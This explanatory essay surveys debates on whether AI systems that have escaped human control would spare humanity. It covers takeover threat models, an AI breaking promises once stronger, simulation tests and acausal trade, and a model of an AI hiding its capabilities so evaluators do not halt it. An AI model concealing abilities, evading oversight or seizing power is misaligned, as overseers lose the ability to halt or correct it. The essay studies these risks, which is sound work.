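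METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon were exactly 16 hours and kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach a month of full-time work in about 15 months, or about 18 months at the slower rate. But the tasks are mostly software work, so an AI could reliably do a month of programming and still be unable to repair a pump.

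The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a related milestone, which is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new estimates. His forecast therefore isn't independent evidence that progress is speeding up.

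These dates are compatible with Lee's. Software engineering could be automated in 2028 while chip-making still depends on people in 2076, so AI could be highly capable but still need humans for nearly half a century. If Cotra is right, that period would probably last less than eight years. The length of this period could matter more to human bargaining power than the date of either milestone.

### Gradual and sudden crossings

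If an AI became independent gradually, it could make a series of small deals with people, compensating them for their cooperation while they still had something to withhold. Neither side would have to rely much on promises about the distant future, because the balance of power would change little between deals. If the AI became independent suddenly, people would have only one promise instead of a series of deals, and the AI could break it as soon as it was stronger.

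This would be worse if it came as a surprise. Replying to *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar project would still be smaller than the world's militaries after becoming a thousand times more productive. He thought slow changes wouldn't usually give one group a decisive advantage. But if AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes some optimists who don't expect a sudden jump, and so expect society to have time to notice and respond to early signs.

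Kokotajlo has proposed a way to delay reaching these thresholds. Under his "Plan A", described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would ban rapid AI improvement through automated research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Each side could destroy the other's newer computing equipment if the deal collapsed. The plan might keep the AI dependent on humans for longer and would let people reverse some of its progress.

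Even a slow crossing of the threshold might be hard to notice. Cotra expects a period in which people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AI could manage without them. People might accept each small loss of leverage because none seemed worth a confrontation on its own.

The AI might also have a reason to hide its abilities. In Mohseni's model, people would halt an AI if they recognised that it was highly capable. If being allowed to continue has value $V$ to the AI and evaluators would catch it hiding with probability $\eta$, the AI benefits from hiding when what it gives up to hide is less than $(1-\eta)V$. This applies to well-meaning and hostile AIs alike, so concealment wouldn't prove bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

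### Doubts about a single threshold

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that superintelligence alone wouldn't produce a rapid catastrophe. The system would also need the right knowledge, or a fast way to get it, and a fast way to turn that knowledge into control over the world. Its knowledge and control would have to be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it would have to misuse them.

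Experiments are the main obstacle in his account, because a cleverer scientist can't make a crystal grow faster. He models intelligence as the chance $\beta$ of choosing the best available experiment instead of picking one at random. If a fraction $r$ of the experiments are useful, the chance of choosing a useful one is

$$\beta + (1-\beta)r$$

If one experiment in ten is useful, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ succeeds 91% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.1$ succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent is about 4.8 times as fast. It can't be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful experiments become. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best experiment needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

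The limit of nine follows from Luuk's model of intelligence, in which agents choose one test at a time and a cleverer agent can't make a test shorter. A superintelligence might run thousands of tests at once, replace some with simulations, or design a single experiment that settled several questions. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that new physical technology would arrive in days, but it doesn't establish how many months or years it would take.

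Requiring permission for certain actions also slowed the most intelligent agents most, because they wasted little time on anything else. In the digital simulations, this cut the advantage of an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ over one with $\beta = 0.1$ from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that governments should worry less about how intelligent an AI is than about what it knows and can control. He argues that an AI controlling something important enough could do enormous damage without being very intelligent, so people could create a dangerous system just by giving an ordinary one too much authority.

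## Whether distant or hidden parties could give it a reason to spare humans

An AI that no longer needs or fears people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. That could be an alien civilisation, someone running our world as a simulation, or a civilisation so far away that the AI will never meet it. The reward could be small, since Christiano and Greenblatt think sparing humans would use no more than about a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach.

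### Selling humans to aliens

Soares expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, but he allows that it might scan people's brains first and keep the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted them. The aliens could then bring the people back and give them somewhere to live.

Storing the scans would take almost no resources. Nobody knows how much data a faithful scan needs, but at 10¹⁵ bytes per brain, scans of eight billion people would total 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. Stored at the density of DNA, they would weigh about 30 kilograms. Even a very small chance of finding a buyer might justify keeping them.

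Payment from distant aliens would give an AI a reason to spare humans only if the AI were patient. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would already have colonised Earth. If the AI and the aliens set out towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by one part in a million per year would value a payment then at about 2 × 10⁻²² of the same payment today.

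Some aliens might think that a copy of a person isn't the same person, and trade only for living humans. An AI that expected to trade with them would have a reason to keep people alive, but perhaps only enough of them to prevent extinction.

### A test the AI might be taking

In Matolcsi's own proposal, which doesn't depend on aliens, a civilisation like ours keeps control of its AI and spreads across a large part of the universe. It could then run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and watch what happens when an AI takes over in one of them. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom discussed a version in *Superintelligence*.

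To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave the humans unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the civilisation gives it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

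An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these tests. Let $p$ be its credence that it is, $R$ the reward for passing, and $c$ the cost of sparing humans if the world is real. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will spare humans when

$$pR > (1-p)\,c \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{R+c}$$

With ten planets as the reward and one planet as the cost, $p$ must exceed 1 in 11. But the true cost is probably much more than one planet, because sparing Earth would also delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi accepts this and would raise the reward to match. Suppose the reward is a millionth of a universe's resources:

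| What the AI gives up if the world is real | Cost, as a share of the universe | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enough computing to run everyone as an upload | 10⁻¹² | 1 in a million |
| Whatever it loses by keeping Earth intact | 10⁻⁹ | About 1 in a thousand |
| Half of everything | 0.5 | 99.9998% |

So a test could plausibly buy Earth but not a large share of the universe.

The AI's credence should depend on how many tests there are. Say that a fraction $q$ of civilisations keep control of their AI and that each of these runs $N$ tests. For every $1-q$ AIs that take over a real world, there are $qN$ that take over a simulated one. The odds of being in a test are then $qN/(1-q)$, and the condition for sparing humans becomes

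$$NR > \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

$NR$ is the total that a successful civilisation spends on rewards. If one civilisation in a hundred succeeds and $c$ is a billionth, each successful one needs to spend about a ten-millionth of its resources. The number of tests makes no difference as long as the total is the same.

Soares said in the discussion under the post that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi agrees, as long as the AI adds up what it can expect to gain across all the worlds it might be in. But he doubts that the first AI to take over will reason so carefully. Like many people, it might simply ask whether it is probably in a simulation. Running a million simulations and dividing the same total reward among them would make the answer clearer and take few extra resources.

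### Whether the AI would take the test seriously

Soares thinks an AI would recognise the real world when it got there. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, so the AI could set itself an enormous calculation and check the answer. This is a good objection to tests run by people today, but a weaker one against a civilisation with galaxies of computers, which could also interfere with the AI's senses and thoughts. Matolcsi suggests that if simulation proved too hard, such a civilisation could use real planets under a sky of fake stars.

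The AI might still want to check whether it is in a test, but checking counts as failing. An AI that checked would lose $R$ if it was in a test and save at most $c$ if it wasn't, so the calculation is much the same as before.

Soares also objects that a sensible AI would ignore threats, because giving in would encourage others to threaten it. Matolcsi's scheme seems to avoid this problem, because the AI gets something even if it fails, and he insists that the testers should never create an AI that would end up wishing it hadn't been created.

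A commenter pointed out that an AI that wins could run tests too, and reward its younger copies for taking everything. If AIs win much more often than humans do, they would have more resources for such tests. Matolcsi replied that the simulations take few resources compared with the rewards. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up ten to gain one. He therefore expects humans to offer larger rewards than the AIs.

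Even an AI that believed all this might kill many people while taking power. Matolcsi proposes reducing the reward with each death, but the reward is tiny compared with the universe the AI would win if its world is real. If destroying a country made its victory even slightly more likely, the test wouldn't stop it. An AI might also prefer one planet it can see to ten promised by simulators it can't.

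### Trade without contact

The last formula works without simulation. A successful civilisation could predict which AIs elsewhere would spare their makers in exchange for some of what the AIs want, and then make those things in its own part of the universe. If an AI values paperclips wherever they exist, it can work out that sparing its makers leads to more paperclips. This is acausal trade, in which agents who never interact cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

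Soares argues that the people who build an AI can't make the same deal with it themselves, by releasing it only if it would later give them a share. They couldn't tell an AI that would keep the bargain from one that would break it, so they would release either kind, and the AI would gain nothing by keeping the bargain. People who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build one that treated them well without a bargain.

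So whatever the AI is offered in return for sparing humans has to come from civilisations that succeeded. In many discussions these are other versions of Earth. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches, and humanity might keep control of AI in some of them. Soares has three objections to relying on these survivors.

#### There may be too few survivors

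Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival may be unsure whether it survives in nearly all branches or hardly any, rather than believing that it survives in 20% of them. If 75 quantum coin flips all had to go the right way for humanity to survive, there would be one surviving branch for every 2⁷⁵ that failed. That is nearly the number of stars in the visible universe, so survivors who gave up everything they had could offer about one star for each failed branch. By the formula above, they couldn't secure an intact Earth in each failed branch if fewer than about one branch in a billion survived.

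Matolcsi replies that the survivors needn't have split from us recently, and that the relevant number is how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, perhaps counting from 200 years ago. He and another participant also argue that odds as low as one in 2⁷⁵ would make Soares's work on AI safety pointless. If ten coin flips' worth of luck could save Soares from an illness and give him an extra week of work, and that week lowered the risk of disaster by one part in ten trillion, the reduction would be billions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

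The argument doesn't quite work, because Soares doesn't know which kind of world he is in. He can work for the sake of the worlds where the result is close while believing that the result isn't close in most doomed worlds. But he agreed that 75 flips would very likely save a doomed world if they happened 50 years earlier, since they could change which people were born.

#### They may have too many failures to pay for

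Going further back brings in more survivors, but these survivors would have less connection with us and many more dead civilisations to consider. They would also have to work out what each AI wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Soares at first argued that survivors could never narrow down the possibilities enough and would waste most of their resources on AIs that had never existed.

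Matolcsi thought survivors could simulate how such AIs come about, estimate how often each goal arises, and divide their spending in proportion. Each AI could then expect its fair share. He proposed a bet to Soares and convinced him on this point while they were settling the terms in private. Survivors could also wait until a real species nearby was about to release a dangerous AI and use that AI as their sample.

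Soares withdrew that argument but still thinks the scheme amounts to selling the humans to local aliens. The aliens could arrive openly, with no need to hide and watch, buy the humans from the AI for one star, and give the humans a second star to live around. Matolcsi would still run some tests, because the AI might eventually learn that no friendly aliens are within reach.

#### They may prefer to spend the money on themselves

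Soares guesses that one big universe full of good lives is better than two small ones, in which case survivors would do better to keep their resources than to trade them away. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for anyone who only wants as many good lives as possible, since it gives up several planets to save one. But he cares more about saving his friends and their children from being killed, and expects others to feel the same.

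The survivors wouldn't all have to agree. Matolcsi puts the cost of a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe, even allowing for rival aliens. If eight billion people shared the universe equally, the shares of just 80 people would cover that. (They would have to pay more if success was rare.)

It is less clear that they would keep their word. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well honour such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. That seems plausible for some people, but by then the danger will be long past, and nothing they do now can force their future selves to keep the promise.

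These arrangements work more like insurance than like a way of making AI safe. They depend on at least one civilisation keeping control of its AI, or finding some other way to give an AI a reason to spare humans.

### Treating its own choice as evidence

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposed what is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, which doesn't require anyone to predict a particular partner. In a large enough universe, there are probably many agents who make decisions in much the same way as you but want different things. If you take their values into account, that is evidence that they are taking yours into account too.

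A prisoner's dilemma between a buyer and a seller shows how this could work. Each gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability $m$. Your expected payoff is $3m$ if you are honest and $m + 5(1-m)$ if you cheat, so honesty is better if $m$ is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. An exact copy of you would always make the same choice, so you would get 3 by being honest and 1 by cheating.

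A superintelligence that reasoned this way might spare humans because some of the agents who think like it, such as an AI serving a successful civilisation, would want it to. It would hope that they were making similar concessions to its own goals. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which no agent knows exactly what the others want or what their circumstances are. The AI would have to estimate how much of the combined bargaining power belonged to agents who cared about creatures like us. If those agents had very little, humans might get nothing.

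Humans might also get nothing if the AI thought that only agents with its own goals reasoned as it did. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions may well be much more correlated with those of agents who share their values. A paperclip maker's choices would then be evidence mostly about the choices of other paperclip makers, which already want what it wants. He doubts that evidential cooperation should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide superintelligences either.

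Some agents would reject this reasoning because they count only what their actions cause, and nothing the AI does on Earth causes anything to happen in a place it can never reach. Competition might not weed such agents out, even though they miss gains that others get. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents don't necessarily acquire more resources by following a decision theory that recommends acausal cooperation. A paperclip made in another universe doesn't help an agent compete in this one. Alien buyers and simulation tests are more robust in this respect, because the AI's own actions would cause it to receive the rewards.

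### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues more broadly that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. These beings might be simulators, alien civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Our world might be a simulation, and even if it isn't, a large enough universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilisations somewhere.

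The members of the host might develop shared norms, as countries have done with the Geneva Convention, either by meeting or by predicting one another's choices. A new superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what these norms were and why following them might benefit it. It could therefore have a reason to behave well even in a region that no member of the host could reach.

Humans would benefit only if the norms protected them, and Bostrom doesn't assume that the norms would. He suggests that the host might care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it is and how easily it can be satisfied. Human values do fairly well by that standard, because most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. If AIs that escaped human control tended to want everything, and to want different things, the host might prefer humans to keep control.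 But if such AIs nearly always ended up with the same goal, and most of the host consisted of them, the host might be happier if humans failed to keep control.

He also argues that people might be wrong to insist on their own norms at any cost, much as a guest would be wrong to ignore the rules of the house. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the framework relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. These assumptions matter here because an AI can't follow norms it has no way of discovering.

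### Payments for harm

Anyone who can pay an AI to spare humans could also pay it to hurt them. Aliens might buy brain scans for experiments or entertainment. Simulators might reward the AI that takes over most efficiently, or one that fills its world with corkscrews. If the AI has credence $p_1$ in a reward $R_1$ for sparing humans and credence $p_2$ in a reward $R_2$ for killing them, it will spare them only if

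$$p_1R_1 > p_2R_2 + (1-p_1-p_2)\,c$$

Two equally likely tests with equal and opposite rewards would cancel out, and the AI would then save itself the cost of sparing anyone.

There is some reason to expect the kinder bidders to outnumber the others. People who survived a dangerous transition to AI would have a particular interest in those who didn't, while most possible beings would have no reason to care either way. Matolcsi thinks that if an AI on Earth considered who might be simulating it, a successful humanity would occur to it first. But there is no data on what distant civilisations want. Soares expects many bidders, few of them friendly to humanity, and thinks that anyone who survived this way would find the result strange rather than nice.

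An AI open to such deals might also attract blackmail. Other agents could threaten to make things it hated unless it did as they asked. For this reason, one commenter advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme now, but only to think it over carefully once humanity was safe.

Even a successful deal might secure very little for humans. Matolcsi asks only for Earth, leaving the AI the rest of the universe. He would also offer the AI two planets instead of ten if it destroyed everyone's bodies but ran their minds on a computer, provided the copies were conscious in the way people are.

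An AI might well choose to upload people instead of sparing Earth. Suppose the rewards keep the ratio of ten to two, with a millionth of the universe for an intact Earth and a fifth of that for uploads. Given the resources the table says the AI would give up for each option, uploading would be worthwhile if it saw at least a 1 in 200,000 chance of being in a test. The extra reward for also sparing Earth would justify the extra resources only if that chance were at least about 1 in 800. An AI whose estimate fell between those figures would scan everyone and then use the planet for something else.

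## Whether a very small amount of care would be enough

An AI might have a weak reason to spare humans because aliens or simulators might pay it to, or because it cares about humans slightly for their own sake. Slight care is a preference for human welfare so weak that the AI would devote only a tiny share of its resources to it. Most people would want much more than that from an AI, but Paul Christiano thinks it could decide whether humans live or die. He and Nate Soares argued about this at length in 2023.

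### Christiano's argument

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that if killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by a billionth at most, even a tiny preference about humans would matter more to it than those resources. He puts a trillionth of humanity's income at about $100 a year, and thinks people would spend much more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

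He then considers humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He puts humanity's share at well over a millionth. People kill cows, but only to achieve some other goal. As Christiano understands Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, they are about 90% confident that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He finds it odd to be so sure that AI systems will be a million times less kind than the one example we have.

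One objection is that any species might assume its own quirks were common. Christiano agrees that people would be making this mistake if they expected AIs to like art, since they would only think to ask about art because they like it themselves. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind. This is a good answer to the charge that humans chose the question to suit themselves, but his only example is still humans, who are a product of evolution.

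Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be a jumble, as human preferences are, and a jumble gives kindness more chances to appear. Suppose an AI has 100 separate motives and each has a 2% chance of including some concern for weak creatures. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one motive includes it is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If the motives all have the same origin, so that either all of them include concern or none do, the probability is still only 2%. The probability therefore depends heavily on how varied the AI's motives are.

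Training could remove motives that lowered an AI's score, but it would struggle to remove one that barely lowered it. A developer would need something like 10¹⁸ trials to tell apart two systems whose success rates differed by a billionth. Christiano concludes that quirks in how minds form will determine whether an AI is slightly kind. But selection that weak could not instill a trace of kindness either.

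The same reasoning makes other slight preferences about humans likely. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want, but he doubted that training would produce spite, because he couldn't see how spite would earn a higher score. The reader suggested that spite might do so if developers trained AIs to compete with one another, or tried to give them a sense of justice.

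### What the AI would care about

Soares thinks an AI could quite easily end up caring about something connected with humans, but he doubts whether this would do them any good, because "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" can mean many things. For example, an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences might or might not let the baby grow up.

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists other ways a small amount of care could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might move everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there,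 allowing the first people to master that world to rule it until the stars died. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

Even an agent that cared about others might want to improve them. Soares guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship instead of just fulfilling their wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that people who wanted to conserve nature would, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI might alter humanity before preserving it.

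An agent can also have a slight preference but devote no resources to it, because it uses them all to satisfy a similar one. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship. Likewise, an AI that liked having humans around might prefer some human-like creature of its own design and use the resources for that instead.

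Christiano replies that most people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated the help. He imagines a weaker species wondering whether humans are about to murder it. One member hopes that humans will let them live as they like on a trillionth of the universe, since humans gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a tiny bit. Another fears that humans will insist on transforming them in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the hopeful one is closer to the truth, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually respect their independence too.

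Soares worried more about help that people would accept than about help they would refuse, because they might agree to each step and still end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. Another participant replied that anyone who feared ruining an alien's life by granting its wishes could just leave the alien alone.

An AI could let people survive by leaving them alone, which wouldn't require a complete theory of human welfare. But it would have to be content with people as they are. The debate made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them in a direction it preferred. He granted that Christiano's argument might support at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this.

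Oliver Habryka, who also took part, thinks an AI might care about people while it is roughly as capable as they are, then stop as it comes to understand more. People once tried to please the spirits they believed made their crops grow. Their descendants don't feel they have abandoned anyone, because they no longer think "spirits" describes anything real. An AI might come to think the same of "the preferences of existing weak agents". Christiano doesn't believe humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for long enough. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness at all would try to stay recognisably kind as it changed itself, which would require it to foresee where its changes were leading.

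### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky expects the difficulty to lie in getting a machine to care at all. In a question session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, he agreed that a very tiny fraction of care would be enough to spare people. But he thinks producing that fraction is basically the same problem as producing full care, just as running Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time would still require writing all of Windows 11.

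Christiano points out that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone planning it. As he summarises Yudkowsky's view, this depended on a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, usually lived among allies, and understood others by empathy. Religion also encouraged them to see morality as real. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to give aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, and AI systems trained by today's methods almost no chance.

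Empathy may be the most important item on the list. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares suggests that human brains model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. This shortcut is convenient for a creature surrounded by others like it, but an AI may have no use for it. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same online supplement, compares expecting an AI to have empathy to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood because you have only seen biological arms.

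Christiano thinks the length of Yudkowsky's list of causes makes kindness less surprising. Suppose each of ten possible causes has an even chance of being present in a given kind of mind. If each cause adds a bit of kindness, about 95% of minds will have at least three of them, and only one in 1,024 will have none. But if kindness needs all ten, only one in 1,024 will be kind. Christiano argues that the causes on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions, and that nothing suggests they all had to occur together.

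AI systems might come to care about humans because developers train them to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward them for appearing kind. Yudkowsky answers that a trained mind often learns to want something that was only correlated with the real target during training. For example, evolution gave people appetites that once led them to eat nourishing food and have children, but now lead them to eat ice cream and use condoms. Christiano notes that human kindness also arose indirectly, yet still extends to creatures our ancestors gained nothing by helping.

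He found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly while humans were rather dumb. A creature that can't work out when helping others will benefit it may do better if it just likes to help. A cleverer creature could help only when it would benefit, so liking to help would be only a disadvantage. If evolution had kept shaping people for long enough after they became clever, they might have lost most of their kindness, and developers do keep training AI systems after the systems become clever.

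Christiano doubts that training would remove kindness from an AI unless kindness put it at a disadvantage. A chatbot that cares about its users and one that only calculates what will please them could earn the same score. But he agrees that if developers trained an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap, it would stop being kind. The risk therefore seems greater for systems that learn by competing for money or beating opponents than for systems that learn by answering questions.

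### How people treat animals

Rough figures on how people treat animals help test Christiano's claim about humans. The world spends over $100 billion a year on conserving nature, or about a thousandth of its income. Some of this is self-interest, since people want clean water and tourists. But even if 99.9% of the spending were self-interested, the rest would still be about a millionth of the world's income.

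Farmed animals get much less. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them chickens. Charities that work for farmed animals probably spend a few hundred million dollars a year, which is a few millionths of world income and less than a cent for each animal killed. That share of income is still thousands of times larger than the share of the Sun's output that Earth needs, as Yudkowsky gives it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The figures support Christiano's argument about care that takes few resources, even for the animals that people treat worst.

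There is much less reason to expect a small amount of care to be enough if sparing humanity takes a larger share of an AI's resources. Moving all the world's caged hens out of their cages would probably cost less than a thousandth of world income, yet most laying hens still live in cages. People seem willing to give up somewhere between a few millionths and a thousandth of their income for hens. An AI that cared about people as much as people care about hens would therefore spare humanity if doing so took a billionth of its resources, but probably not if it took a thousandth.

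The same is true of land. About a sixth of the world's land is in protected areas, but much of this is high, dry, cold or remote land that few people wanted to farm. Farming, which destroyed much of frogs' habitat, takes up more than a third of the total.

One reader of the debate objected that people put far more resources into using animals than into helping them, so a slight kindness is no protection against a stronger conflicting desire. This explains the hens' situation quite well, since they suffer because people want eggs. But an indifferent AI would not want anything humans produce, so the warning applies mainly to AIs that want something from people.

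Conservation also shows how much depends on what one cares about. In New Zealand, people who care about nature kill huge numbers of rats, stoats and possums to protect native birds. Conservationists mostly try to save species, and often let individual animals starve. An AI that cared about humanity in this way might keep a few thousand people and let the rest die.

Soares suggests that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same material into something more useful. He thinks the number of cows might collapse if laboratories learned to grow good, cheap meat. The cows that remained would be better evidence of human kindness than today's herds.

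### A small share of a very large universe

An agent that cares slightly about something may still spend nothing on it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe contains whole galaxies, and an AI that cares slightly about humans might still prefer those galaxies to Earth.

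Another reader, commenting on the Redwood Research version of the notes, tried to describe an AI that would spare humans. This AI loses one unit of value for each person killed and gains 1,000 from each star it can use, so killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader thought this was enough, because eight million stars are a tiny part of the universe.

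But it isn't nearly enough. The region within reach of the AI's probes holds about 10²¹ stars, so a billionth of that is a trillion stars, over 100,000 times what this AI would give up. It wouldn't even keep people as uploads if that meant giving up a billion stars, a trillionth of the total.

In response to the peaches example, Greenblatt said that by slight motivation he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He finds this sort of care natural. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critic agreed that many humans care in this way but thought it a poor description of AI systems trained by reward.

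Evidence from human spending can't settle this, because nobody has ever had to decide whether to give up resources on the scale of a galaxy. But if Greenblatt is right, slight care might secure more than survival. A patient AI that cared enough to accept the initial delay could easily spare a whole star for people later.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt put numbers on these considerations in 2025. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power, and estimates how many people would die. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and all his figures are judgements with no experimental data behind them.

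He thinks it 85% likely that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them. He puts the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at 20%. The systems might be impatient, for instance, or locked in a race with one another, or might simply never get round to such a tiny priority. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is then

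$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.68$$

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a strong motive, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources. This leads him to lower the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 72%. It rises a little more because some systems might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

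He adds 4% for the chance that the systems want to kill everyone or alter people so drastically that it amounts to death, and 5% for the chance that nobody survives the takeover itself. The total is 24%, or about 25%. If humanity does survive, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

or about half.

The 85% has the most influence on the chance of extinction. Greenblatt holds that everyone would die if the systems had no motive to spare people, and the chance of that is 15%, the same as his figure for extinction through industry. Suppose the two always go together, and that other causes kill everyone in about a tenth of the remaining cases, as his figures imply. Changing only the 85% then gives these results:

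| Chance of at least a slight motive | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 15% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | About 24% |
| 50% | About 55% |
| 12.5% | About 89% |

The 30% for a strong motive barely affects his calculation, since it changes the 72% by only four points.

Care accounts for only part of the 85%. In a later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself be slightly kind at roughly 50% or a little higher, and thought trade with other parties was more likely to give it a motive to spare humans. If the two motives are independent and the chance of kindness is 50%, the chance of a motive from trade must be 70% for the total to reach 85%. Someone who accepted his estimate for kindness but expected no such trade with aliens, simulators or distant civilisations would put the chance of a motive at 50% and the chance of extinction at about 55%.

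The 4% figure depends on what the AI would care about, which is disputed. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains to approve of it, or changes them into very different people without their informed consent. If Soares were right, and half of the systems with a motive to keep people warped everyone this badly, the chance of extinction would be nearly 60% by Greenblatt's definition.

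Slight care would protect people during the takeover no better than a small reward from simulators would. Greenblatt expects about a quarter of humanity to die at that stage on average, which accounts for about 20 percentage points of his 50% estimate.

### Other estimates

The reader who proposed the AI that trades lives against stars put the chance of even slight care, including care that others reward the AI for, at 10 to 15% at most. Preferences left over from training contributed only about 1%, because the reader thought developers skilled enough to instil real care could also prevent a takeover. Greenblatt answered a similar objection by saying that a small preference could easily appear without much effort by developers, as it did in humans. The last row of the table uses the middle of the reader's range, and changing this one input raises the estimated chance of extinction from about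 a quarter to almost nine in ten.

Another critic put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, for a different reason. Greenblatt's calculation includes many outcomes in which some people die and others live, but this critic expects AI to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. The critic argues that people would fight if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and that an AI that had to fight them would have a reason to kill the rest. The critic compares this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which leave no survivors, while few kill close to half the people on board. The comparison is loose, but Greenblatt does say little about how people would respond to the industry that was killing them.

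Greenblatt bases his fairly low figure for deaths during the takeover partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small part of a country's population. But as a reader replied, coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI may not.

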